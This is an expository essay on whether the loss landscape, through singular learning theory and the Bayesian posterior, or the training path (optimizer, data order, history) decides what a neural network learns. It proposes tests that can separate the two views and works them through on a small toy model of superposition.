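# Does the loss landscape or the training path decide what a neural network learns? Tests that can tell them apart

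## Loss landscapes, training trajectories and the Bayesian prediction

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer collects examples of the outputs it should give, and a computer adjusts the parameters bit by bit until the training loss is low. The training loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the examples. Every possible setting of the parameters has a loss, so the loss is a function on a space with one dimension per parameter. Researchers picture this function as terrain, called the loss landscape, with the settings that have the lowest loss at the bottom of the valleys.

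The rule that changes the parameters is the optimizer. Gradient descent works out which direction is downhill and moves every parameter a small step that way. Doing this with all the data at every step is expensive, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples:

w ← w − η · g(w)

In this rule, w stands for all the parameters, η is the step size, and g(w) is the slope computed on the batch. The batch slope is correct on average but has some error at each step, which larger batches reduce. A run's trajectory is the sequence of values that w takes.

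Such a run could end in an enormous number of places. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, recalls that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels, even random ones, on n points in d-dimensional space. Fitting the training data therefore rules out very little, and parameter settings that agree on the training examples can disagree widely elsewhere. Levine gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to move right. Moving right and reaching the coin earned the same score until the coin was moved. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, call this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not single out one solution. Solutions with equal loss can behave differently on off-distribution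 inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from the training data.

So something other than the value of the loss must determine which solution a training run reaches. It might be the shape of the landscape, since some solutions sit in much larger valleys than others, or it might be the training path, which depends on the starting point, the optimizer and the order of the data. The explanation based on shape has a worked-out mathematical theory, which comes from Bayesian statistics.

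### The posterior and its free energy

A Bayesian learner never picks one setting. It starts with a prior φ(w), a probability for each setting before any data arrive, and then reweights every setting by how well it predicted the data. Write L(w) for the average loss over n training examples, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The weight of a setting is then

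φ(w) · exp(−n · L(w))

Dividing these numbers by their total turns them into probabilities, which form the Bayesian posterior. Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss produce large differences in weight. With 1,000 examples, a setting whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight if both have the same prior.

A tempered posterior multiplies n in the exponent by an extra parameter, β. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best-fitting settings. Physicists would call 1/β the temperature.

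In a continuous space, any single setting has negligible probability, so it is more useful to compare regions. A region's free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of the total weight in that region. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. A region can have low free energy because it contains very good settings or because it contains a huge number of fairly good ones.

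Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, worked out how these two routes trade off. His subject, singular learning theory, covers models in which different parameters can compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. For the region around a solution, with L the loss at that solution, his formula is

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly, and its coefficient λ is the learning coefficient. The third is small, since at a million examples log n is about 13.8 and log log n about 2.6. The bounded terms, which include the prior's weight on the region, eventually drop out of the comparison, but this can take a lot of data. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory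 with Daniel Murfet* that the constant term was not insignificant at the sample sizes his group used in its toy experiments.

### What the learning coefficient measures

Let K(w) be the excess loss, the amount by which a setting's expected loss on fresh data exceeds the best achievable. Now ask how much parameter volume has an excess loss of at most ε, and shrink ε towards zero. For the smooth functions that the theory covers, the volume behaves like

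V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent is λ, and the multiplicity m determines the power of the logarithmic factor. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so near-optimal settings remain plentiful.

With one parameter w and K = w², the settings within tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

Next take two parameters and K = a²b², on the square where both run from −1 to 1. The best settings form a cross, the two axes. A point is within tolerance when |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where a and b are both positive, every point with a below √ε qualifies, which makes a strip of area √ε. Beyond the strip, b can go no higher than √ε/a, and the area under that curve is √ε · log(1/√ε). The four quarters together come to

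4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε)

The exponent is still 1/2 even though there are now two parameters, but there is also a logarithmic factor, so m = 2. An ordinary round bowl, K = a² + b², has a near-optimal area of πε. At ε = 0.0001, the cross has an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times the bowl's area of about 0.0003.

Statisticians call the bowl a regular point. In d dimensions its near-optimal region is a ball of radius √ε (or a squashed ball), with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and each parameter adds half a log n to the penalty λ log n. A valley has a smaller λ. Murfet's example has ten parameters, but its excess loss is a sum of only eight squares, so two directions are free and λ is 4 instead of the 5 of a regular point. Directions that are flatter than quadratic lower λ further. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) works out the example w₁²w₂⁴, for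 which λ is 1/4.

Two bowls with the same number of dimensions have the same λ even if one is a hundred times steeper, because curvature affects only the constant c. λ therefore differs from sharpness, the largest second derivative of the loss at a solution, which much of the literature on "flat minima" uses.

The volume law explains why the posterior shifts towards low λ. With n examples, the posterior weight stays high only where the excess loss is below roughly 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume law gives this region a volume of about n^(−λ). For two solutions with equal loss, the nL terms cancel, and the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ grow like n raised to the difference in λ. If the difference is 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies the odds by a hundred.

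When the losses differ, the solution the posterior favours depends on n. Suppose a simple solution has a λ that is lower by 10 and a loss that is higher by 0.01 per example. Ignoring the smaller terms, its log-odds are 10 log n − 0.01n, so the posterior favours it until n reaches roughly 9,100 and favours the more accurate solution after that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, writing about AI safety, worry that while data are limited, a crude approximation to the behaviour developers wanted could hold most of the probability.

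A solution with a low λ is easy for a particular model to hit, but it may not be simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends an easy function, such as the identity, with a random lookup table. The easy function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the posterior will tend towards the lookup table. Whether low λ corresponds to everyday simplicity in real networks is an open question.

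### Measuring it at one solution

A trained network sits at one particular solution, w₀, so Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient (LLC) by restricting the volume count to a small ball around it. Nobody can count volume in a million dimensions, but there is a way round through sampling. Their estimator is

LLC estimate = n · β · (average loss near w₀ − loss at w₀), with β = 1/log n

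The average is over settings drawn from the tempered posterior, with an added penalty that keeps them close to w₀. Lau and colleagues draw them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with extra random noise at every step.

A quadratic example shows why this returns λ. When the excess loss is a sum of squares, each squared direction raises the average loss by exactly 1/(2nβ), which becomes 1/2 when multiplied by nβ. Flat directions add nothing, and a direction in which the loss grows like w⁴ adds 1/4. In effect, the estimator perturbs the solution and measures how much the loss rises. Its estimates match the known exact values in deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together.

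### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

Watanabe's theorem describes the posterior in the limit of unlimited data and does not involve an optimizer. It holds under technical conditions. One is that the loss must be analytic, which is not the case for networks with kinked activation functions.

Even a Bayesian learner may be far from the large-data limit. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but argues that real networks have too many parameters for the amount of data they see. It also objects that the theory requires exactly flat directions. Its best example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two matrices. The singular learning formula works when some of the target's singular values (its strengths along its main directions) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks the singular values shrink gradually,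 with no gap, and according to the essay the formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. The essay leaves out most of the mathematics, so the objection is serious but not demonstrated. If it is right, the posterior still ranks solutions by free energy, but λ log n may be a poor guide to the ranking.

The larger gap is between the posterior and SGD. Lau and colleagues say the role of the LLC is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link to SGD conjectural, and Levine lists it as an open problem.

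If the random error in SGD's steps were Gaussian, equally strong in all directions and the same everywhere, a long run would visit each region of the landscape in proportion to its probability under a tempered posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the temperature as proportional to η/(nB), where B is the batch size. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that this argument assumes uniform noise and a landscape without degenerate valleys, and that neural networks have neither. SGD's noise varies across the landscape and is much stronger in some directions than in others. It also weakens along degenerate directions, so SGD can get stuck where a Bayesian learner would move on.

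*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds that a Bayesian theory agrees with networks trained with the Adam optimizer, but only because the procedure discards the training runs that stalled in poor minima. The Bayesian posterior cannot get stuck in this way at any positive temperature.

### The two views

On the landscape-determined view, the loss function, the prior and the amount of data determine the probability of ending in each solution, up to one overall temperature. Changing the optimizer might change that temperature but should not otherwise affect the probabilities. Watanabe's formula is one way to calculate these probabilities, but the view does not depend on it. The closely related volume hypothesis requires only that solutions that generalise fill most of the low-loss space.

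On the trajectory-determined view, the chance of reaching a given solution changes with the optimizer, its settings, the data order or the training history, even when the loss function and the data stay the same. Proponents can accept that the landscape matters, but they claim that two runs on the same landscape can reach systematically different solutions, and that no single temperature accounts for the difference.

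Much of the evidence people cite for the landscape view also fits the view that the training path decides what a network learns. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments on transformers (the architecture behind language models) in which SGD first approached a general solution with a low LLC and later moved to a memorising one with a higher LLC. A posterior would move in the same order as the number of training examples grows, which is encouraging for the Bayesian prediction. But deep linear networks also learn in stages of rising complexity, and when their starting weights are small, the equations of gradient descent explain the order without a posterior. Starting from large weights produces a different kind of learning on the same loss. Murfet speculated to Filan that the prior could absorb this effect through the bounded terms of the formula, but the prior would then have to encode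 how the run began.

The most pointed objection is that there is no known mechanism to draw SGD to the most singular points. It is easy to see why noise would move a run from a narrow basin to a broad one, an idea older than singular learning theory. The theory also gives special weight to points where valleys cross, like the centre of the a²b² cross, but an optimizer moves downhill until it stops, without taking volume into account. On the a²b² loss, gradient descent in tiny steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at a = 0.5, b = 1 ends on the axis at b ≈ 0.87. Only a run that starts exactly on a diagonal reaches the centre.

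Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, shows that noise changes this. When a run sits on an axis, random kicks keep knocking it slightly off, to where the loss slopes gently down towards the centre. Averaged over many kicks, this slope produces an inward drift of about 1/x at distance x from the centre. The drift grows without bound near the centre, and by Larsson's heuristic calculation the run reaches the centre and stays there. His general theorem also suggests that the process descends through more and more singular sets for as long as it can reach them by moving along the valley floor.

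So the objection no longer holds for noise that is equal in all directions. It still holds for SGD's own noise, because Larsson's method does not carry over to uneven noise. He also leaves open whether the process converges to the limit he describes, and his result concerns the loss on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's λ is a property of the expected loss on fresh data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, warns against treating SGD's drift toward flat solutions as universal, since it depends on the model.

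Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, take a position in between. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to enter than others, and derive a local steady state that is a tempered posterior corrected for accessibility. The derivation assumes large batches and replaces the uneven noise at each location with a single number. This number acts as the temperature and depends on the local λ and on how freely SGD moves. A temperature that varies between solutions is incompatible with the landscape view, so if their account is right, the posterior and the optimizer both affect where training ends.

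## Three tests and what each has to hold fixed

The claim that the loss landscape decides what a network learns can mean three different things, and an experiment that rules out one may not rule out the other two.

The strongest version of the landscape view is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The chance of ending in a region then equals the region's posterior probability, with the actual number of training examples in the exponent and no free parameters. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this the strong volume hypothesis and think it is probably false for real networks. They consider a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. If runs start from a round cloud of points and move downhill without noise, the cloud shrinks by a factor of e^(−ht) in a direction of curvature h. With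 curvatures of 1 and 4, the cloud is about 20 times narrower in the steep direction after one unit of time and about 400 times narrower after two. The posterior is only twice as narrow in that direction, whatever the temperature. SGD's noise does not correct the mismatch, because it is stronger in steeper directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore make a weaker claim, that training gets the probabilities right between basins but may get them wrong within a basin.

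A more cautious version allows one adjustable number, the temperature. In the tempered posterior, n and β appear only as a product, so N = nβ acts as an effective number of examples, and raising the temperature has the same effect as throwing data away. A region's free energy becomes

F = N·L + λ log N + c

where c collects everything else. Researchers disagree about what sets the temperature of an SGD run. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists several proposals, from the ratio of step size to batch size to a separate temperature for each layer. Anyone free to choose a temperature per layer, or per valley, could fit almost any outcome, which is why the landscape view allows only one.

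The broadest version counts the full geometry, including the slopes and the barriers between valleys, and is very hard to refute. For a given starting point, the loss determines the whole path of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the landscape decides the outcome almost by definition. Scherlis and Belrose note that the probability of starting somewhere that leads to a given behaviour is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. No experiment with a single optimizer could contradict this.

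Comparing two optimizers gives a partial test of whether the loss alone decides what a network learns. A slope depends on how one measures distance between settings, and the loss function does not include a measure of distance. For example, replacing a weight w by 10u leaves every network's loss unchanged, but at the same learning rate a gradient step on u moves w a hundred times as far as a step on w would. Adam and natural gradient descent (which measures distance by how much the network's outputs change) differ from SGD partly in how they measure distance. If they end in different places from the same starting points, the loss alone did not decide. Levine cites a derivation by Khan and Rue of SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of one Bayesian update rule, but different approximations can still lead to different solutions.

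| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | The optimizer | Data, loss function, distribution of starting weights | Both posterior versions, and the claim that the loss alone decides |
| Reversed ordering | The problem, until the optimizer prefers the solution with higher free energy | One temperature for all the solutions compared | The pure posterior, and the tempered one if no temperature restores the ordering |
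| Different histories | Data order or earlier training | Data, final loss function, optimizer, a long final phase | Both posterior versions |

### Matched pairs

A matched pair has equal loss and equal λ, so neither can explain a preference for one member over the other.

Two networks can behave differently and still have the same free energy, so finding such a pair doesn't refute the landscape view. Suppose a model predicts y as a·x₁ + b·x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both always equal y in the training data. The loss is proportional to (a + b − 1)², so every point on the line a + b = 1 has zero loss. The solution (1, 0) uses only x₁ and (0, 1) uses only x₂, so their predictions differ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. Both have λ = 1/2, and with a prior that treats a and b alike, they have exactly the same free energy. A Bayesian learner would then favour a over b half the time, so the landscape view also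 predicts runs of both kinds.

How often runs reach each solution, however, can depend on the step sizes. When a and b have the same step size, gradient descent changes them by the same amount, so a − b stays constant during a run. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, which also serves as the prior, half the runs end with a larger than b, and the spread of endpoints along the line matches the posterior's. If the step size for a is instead nine times the step size for b, the average endpoint moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). With starting weights that have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 81% of runs then end with a larger than b. The data, loss and prior have not changed, and by symmetry the posterior probability that a is larger than b is still 50% at every temperature. A result like this would count against both posterior versions.

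Real pairs of valleys are not mirror images, and they can still differ after their loss and λ are matched. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, combine the remaining differences into one constant per region, which includes the region's share of the prior and the term with the multiplicity m. These differences can be large. If one valley is a hundred times steeper than another in ten directions, λ is the same but the near-optimal volume is ten billion times smaller. A multiplicity of 2 instead of 1 multiplies the odds by about 14 at a million examples. So a lopsided result from one optimizer does not refute the landscape explanation.

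Comparing two optimizers gets round this. Scherlis and Belrose split the log-odds of ending in region A rather than region B into two parts:

log-odds = log (prior volume of A / prior volume of B) + log (average density in A / average density in B)

Density here means how much more likely a setting of the weights is after training than it was at the start. The volume part is the same for every optimizer that starts from the same distribution, so it cancels when one subtracts SGD's log-odds from Adam's and doesn't need to be measured. Any remaining difference comes from the optimizers. The strong volume hypothesis holds that the density part is zero for solutions of equal loss, so any reliable difference between the optimizers would refute it. Scherlis and Belrose also offer a weaker hypothesis, that the volume part is the larger of the two, which is compatible with a modest difference. They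 expect the optimizer to have some effect, and suggest that Adam often generalises worse than SGD because it partly undoes the volume advantage of simple functions.

If the losses or λ values are not matched exactly, temperature can still affect the odds. When two optimizers run at temperatures a hundred times apart and the true λ values differ by 0.5, the odds can shift tenfold from temperature alone. A loss gap of 0.0001 changes the odds by a factor of about 150 at N = 50,000. A shift is much more convincing if it persists when each optimizer's step size and batch size change. Detecting a change from 50% to 70% with the usual statistical standards takes roughly 90 seeds per optimizer.

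### Reversed orderings

A more direct challenge is to show that the optimizer keeps reaching whichever of two solutions has the higher free energy, but which one that is depends on N. The simple solution in the earlier example has lower free energy than the more accurate one only up to about 9,100 examples. With 50,000 examples, the log-odds against the simple solution are about 392, so if every run still ended there, it would look like very strong evidence against the posterior. But if the temperature were ten times higher than assumed, N would be 5,000, and the log-odds would be about 35 in the simple solution's favour.

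This appeal to temperature has some support, because the temperature of SGD does seem to vary. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, trained image classifiers at fixed step sizes and defined temperature as the rate at which the settled loss rises with the spread of the weights. This temperature rose with the step size. In networks large enough to fit all their data, it fell to zero at small step sizes, where the loss alone would decide between solutions. Someone who thinks the landscape decides what a network learns could therefore explain a simple solution by a high temperature and an accurate one by a low temperature.

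An independent measurement of temperature would prevent this, but the one from Sadrtdinov and colleagues is not quite the right kind. They estimate the spread from 1,000 points along a single run, so their temperature describes how a run moves around where it settled, and the same number may not govern the choice between distant valleys. They also choose the temperature so that the free energy is lowest at the observed step size, which means the agreement is partly built in. Their main finding is that such a temperature exists over a wide range and rises steadily.

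Training time can also be used to explain away a failed prediction. Chen and colleagues propose that each sudden transition during SGD training has an underlying transition of the posterior as the number of examples grows. It is then natural to treat a longer run as one with a larger N, and to say that a run that ended in the wrong place needed more training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* does not equate sample size with training time. It uses λ only to rank solutions on a fixed dataset, and treats the timing of any move between them as determined by the optimizer. This is cleaner, but a run in the lower-ranked solution can still count as unfinished unless the experimenter sets a sufficient training time in advance.

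The clearest test uses a solution with higher loss and higher λ than its rival. Both N·L and λ log N are then larger for that solution at every N above 1, so no temperature or effective sample size can make it the more probable one. Only the constant c could, but c does not grow with the data, while the penalty from the other two terms does. If the λ values differ by 2, ten times as much data should cut the odds of the worse solution by at least a factor of 100. If the optimizer still reaches that solution just as often, the constant does not explain why.

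Three solutions can give an equally clean case even when none is worse than another on both counts. Suppose their λ values are 10, 25 and 30 and their losses are 0.02, 0.015 and 0. The middle solution beats the simplest only when N exceeds about 31,000, and beats the most complex only when N is below about 2,600. No N satisfies both conditions, so the middle solution should not be the most common outcome at any temperature, unless the constants are very unequal.

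### Different histories

The posterior weight of a setting depends on its average loss over the examples, which is the same in any order. Two runs with the same data and the same final loss function therefore have the same posterior at any given temperature, regardless of their earlier training. A lasting difference between them would count against both posterior versions. The full geometry could still explain it, since a barrier might keep each run in the valley where its history left it.

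AI safety researchers discuss this question in terms of path dependence, which they define as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. Path dependence is high if small changes in training can greatly change how the final model generalises, including on off-distribution inputs. If it is low, one can predict the outcome from a prior and the data and ignore the dynamics, which is roughly the landscape view. The definition combines several properties, such as variation between seeds and the survival of early structures, and its proponents say they only suspect these go together.

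In the online discussion of this definition, participants disagreed about whether deliberately steering a network to a different result counts as path dependence. One described a wide two-layer network trained on toy data. Penalizing large weights for only the first hundred or so steps led it to a different decision boundary from the one it found with no penalty, and the difference lasted at least 5,000 steps. The same participant argued that training can be strongly path-dependent even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same place, because a simple intervention can steer training to the exception. The other side accepted that such interventions probably work but would not call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference in ordinary training.

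Steering training with a temporary penalty can separate the two views, because once the penalty is gone, the data and the loss are the same as they would have been without it, so the posterior is the same too. But a noiseless optimizer placed exactly at any minimum will stay there, so with enough interference anyone can produce any solution, and we learn nothing new from that. A lasting difference is more interesting when it comes from a mild intervention, such as a brief penalty or a change in data order.

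Order can matter because the slope changes along the way. If a run takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, the second slope comes from wherever the first step landed. Swapping the batches moves the result by

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

to leading order, where g is the slope on a batch and H its matrix of second derivatives. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) derives this formula, and *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) checked it on several models, where the measured gap was between 99% and 100% of the predicted one for step sizes up to 0.01. It holds for one small step on each batch, and whether it predicts anything about hundreds of steps is an empirical question.

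Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous step to the current one, which makes the swap's immediate effect far larger. The swap then moves the result by ημ(g_B − g_A), which shrinks in proportion to η rather than η². At η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.009 instead of 0.0001. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) is about this kind of effect. Most of the effect disappears as the stored momentum decays over later steps. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, give the half-life as about 7 steps for μ = 0.9, and about 700 for the slower averages that Adam keeps at a setting of 0.999. To find out what history did to the weights, an experimenter should reset the momentum and averages before the final phase, or run that phase long enough for them to decay.

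The final phase also has to be long because networks forget earlier tasks, and without a shared final phase the comparison mostly shows which data came last. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks from identical weights on handwritten digits, one on 0–4 and then 5–9, the other in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits for 10,000 updates, and Mutlu compared them once both had reached 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 points of each other.

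*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) suggests how long the runs need to be. It conjectures that a network's outputs stop depending on its starting distribution after a time of order one over the effective weight decay, which is the step size multiplied by the strength of the pull on the weights towards zero. With typical values of 0.1 and 0.0005, that is about 20,000 steps. Mutlu used no weight decay, so the conjecture gives no finite time for those runs. Even the longest, with 50,000 shared updates, could therefore show only that a difference lasts that long, and Mutlu claims no more than that.

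Any two runs differ a little, so a difference between histories means something only if it exceeds the difference between seeds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights and the data order of language models separately. Neither changed the broad course of training much, though data order perhaps mattered slightly more. One run that failed to learn looked quite different, and in a small experiment such a run could be mistaken for an effect of history. Mutlu's controls do not include two runs with the same task order and different shuffles, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from task order. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend copying the complete state of a run, changing one thing in one copy, feeding both copies the same batches for a while, and comparing their predictions over many seeds.

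The order must also carry no extra information about the labels. There are 1,000! ways to arrange 1,000 examples, so the arrangement can encode about 8,500 bits, while the labels of 1,000 examples in ten classes take only about 3,300. An order sorted by the right answer, or by a difficulty score computed from it, is in effect additional training data. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) treats data order as an information channel in this sense. If a network learns a different rule from such an order, the posterior on the unordered data is the wrong prediction to compare it with. A random shuffle avoids the problem. Mutlu's main experiment has the problem because it groups the digits by label, so Mutlu repeated it with all ten digits in both phases and rotated the images by 90 degrees in one of them.

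## A small model whose learning coefficients are known exactly

The tests above need the loss and the learning coefficient λ of each competing solution, but for most networks researchers have only noisy estimates of λ. Chen and colleagues studied a network with 18 parameters, which is small enough to calculate λ exactly. Its main solutions can be drawn as polygons.

### Six features in two dimensions

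The network is a version of the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. It takes in six numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to reconstruct the original six:

output = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples.

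Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, one for each input. The network stores an input by moving along its arrow, and reads it back by measuring how far the stored point lies in that arrow's direction. Arrows at right angles do not interfere, but six arrows in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. An input therefore leaks into its neighbours' outputs, and negative biases suppress some of the leak.

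Chen and colleagues prove that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. In the 6-gon, every input has an arrow. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon, the sixth has length zero, and a negative bias keeps the sixth output at zero. The 5+ solution is the same pentagon with a sixth bias of 1/12, so the sixth output is always 1/12. That is the best constant guess, because each input is on a sixth of the time and averages 1/2 when it is on.

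| Solution | Free directions, out of 18 | λ | Loss | Penalty from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 | at least 3.62 |
| 5+ | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

You can check most of this table by hand. Ignoring an input adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss, which is most of the 5-gon's loss. Guessing 1/12 instead of zero for that input lowers the loss by 1/144, which is exactly the difference in loss between 5 and 5+. The 6-gon ignores no inputs, so all of its loss comes from crowding.

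Near each of these solutions, the loss is either constant or grows quadratically in every direction, so λ is half the number of quadratic directions. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves the 6-gon with 17 quadratic directions out of 18 and λ = 8.5. The 5-gon's sixth bias and the two coordinates of its sixth arrow can also vary slightly without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. In the 5+ solution, the sixth bias has to be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow exactly zero, so those three directions count again and λ is 8.5.

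The last column is half the squared length of the parameter vector. The standard normal prior that Chen and colleagues use adds this amount to the free energy. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so the prior adds more to its free energy.

### The sample size at which the 5-gon and 6-gon swap places

The 5-gon has the lower λ and the 6-gon the lower loss, so the posterior's preference depends on n. Setting the two free energies equal gives the critical sample size:

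n × 0.02055 = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The left side is the 6-gon's advantage in fit, and the right side is its extra complexity plus its extra penalty from the prior. Both sides are about 12.35 at n = 601, the value Chen and colleagues report. Without the prior's contribution, the two sides would be equal at about n = 445, so the constants matter at this scale.

Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so its negative logarithm is half the loss in the table. This halves the 6-gon's advantage per example from 0.02055 to 0.010275, and the same equation then gives a critical size of about 1,317. Leaving out the factor of ½ is equivalent to doubling β, the inverse temperature, in the tempered posterior.

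To find where the swap actually happens, Chen and colleagues sampled settings from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move through parameter space and visit each region in proportion to its probability. For each sample size they used ten datasets and six chains per dataset. They sorted the settings by the number of corners in the arrows' outline and the number of positive biases, and checked the sorting by inspecting clusters of similar settings. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

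This appears to match 601 closely, but according to the appendix, the sampler used the likelihood that includes the half. With the half and the same constants, the 5-gon should still lead by about 17 to 1 at n = 1,000, where the sampler found mostly 6-gons. The sampling code may have left out the half too, or the constants may be wrong. They include only the prior's density at each polygon, not how steep the valleys are or how much room there is in their flat directions. If the constants differed by about −3 instead of 2.75, the swap would come at 650 with the half included. Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood. The experiment does show that the swap happens, in the predicted direction and within about a factor of two of the predicted sample size, but the closer agreement could be luck.

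A version with five inputs gives some further support. Its 4+ solution, a square with one constant guess, has a lower loss than the plain square. But the formula predicts that the 4+ solution never holds most of the posterior, because the pentagon overtakes the square before 4+ does. The sampling results matched this prediction.

### What SGD did on the same landscape

Chen and colleagues then trained the six-input network with SGD in two experiments. In the first, they drew 1,000 training examples and started each run at a 4-gon with a little random noise added, so that runs would pass through high-loss solutions early. They used batches of 20 and a step size of 0.005 for 4,500 passes through the data (225,000 steps). Roughly a quarter of the 30 runs moved from one plateau to another.

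The second experiment had 400 runs, each starting from a random sample of the posterior at n = 100 and again using 1,000 training examples. In both experiments the loss settled on plateaus whose heights matched the losses of known polygons. Chen and colleagues also estimated the LLC during training and found that it rose at each transition as the loss fell, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

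Most of the transitions were between different kinds of 4-gon, which differ in how many unused inputs have a positive bias and how many corners a large negative bias has switched off. The longest chain started at a 4-gon with one switched-off corner and went through 4+ and the 5-gon to 5+. No chain in SGD training reached the 6-gon, although the transition from 5 to 6 is the clearest one in the posterior. Chen and colleagues say this transition may happen in SGD, but with a low probability per step.

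The network's equations may explain why it is so rare. In the 5-gon, the sixth output is zero for every input, and a ReLU that outputs zero passes no slope back. If the sixth arrow is short, it has no effect on the other outputs either. The slope in the sixth arrow and the sixth bias is therefore zero on every example, so neither the average slope nor SGD's noise moves them. A run well inside this valley stays there however long training lasts. A sampler that adds random noise in every direction can drift along the flat part until the sixth output becomes nonzero for some inputs.

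### Runs that stop at 5+

The 5+ solution has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so a run that stops there seems to end with a worse fit and no reduction in complexity. The constants or the temperature might explain why it stops there.

The constants favour 5+ because its parameters are smaller, but only by a factor of about 16. The 6-gon's better fit makes up for this at around 200 examples. At 1,000 examples, the formula favours the 6-gon by about 50,000 to 1, or about 58 to 1 if the likelihood includes the factor of one half.

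A higher temperature doesn't make 5+ the most likely solution either. Suppose SGD behaves like a posterior with an effective sample size N of 200. The 6-gon and 5+ are then about equally likely, but the plain 5-gon is 700 times as likely as 5+ because it has a lower λ. The 5+ solution overtakes the 5-gon only when N is above about 1,600, and by then the 6-gon is more than a hundred million times as likely as 5+. The 5+ solution comes closest at N ≈ 601, where the 5-gon and 6-gon are each still about 230 times as likely. Like the middle solution in the three-solution example above, 5+ should not be the most likely at any temperature. The constants are uncertain, but the sampler also found 5+ only rarely between n = 500 and n = 1,000.

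So the order is reversed, and the likely cause is a barrier between 5+ and the 6-gon, where the loss has to rise before it can fall. Suppose a run at 5+ begins to grow a sixth arrow of small length u. The sixth output then responds to its own input, which lowers the total error by about 0.58u². It also picks up interference from the other five inputs, which raises the total error by about 1.14u². Averaged over the six inputs, the loss rises by about 0.09u² whichever way the arrow points.

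The posterior sampler had the same problem. At n = 4,000, where the 6-gon should hold nearly all the probability, most of the MCMC chains started in 5+ and rarely left. Only one of them reached the 6-gon, and the share of 6-gons sampled depended mainly on how many chains had started in the 6-gon. The sampler targets the posterior exactly and would get the proportions right if it ran for long enough.

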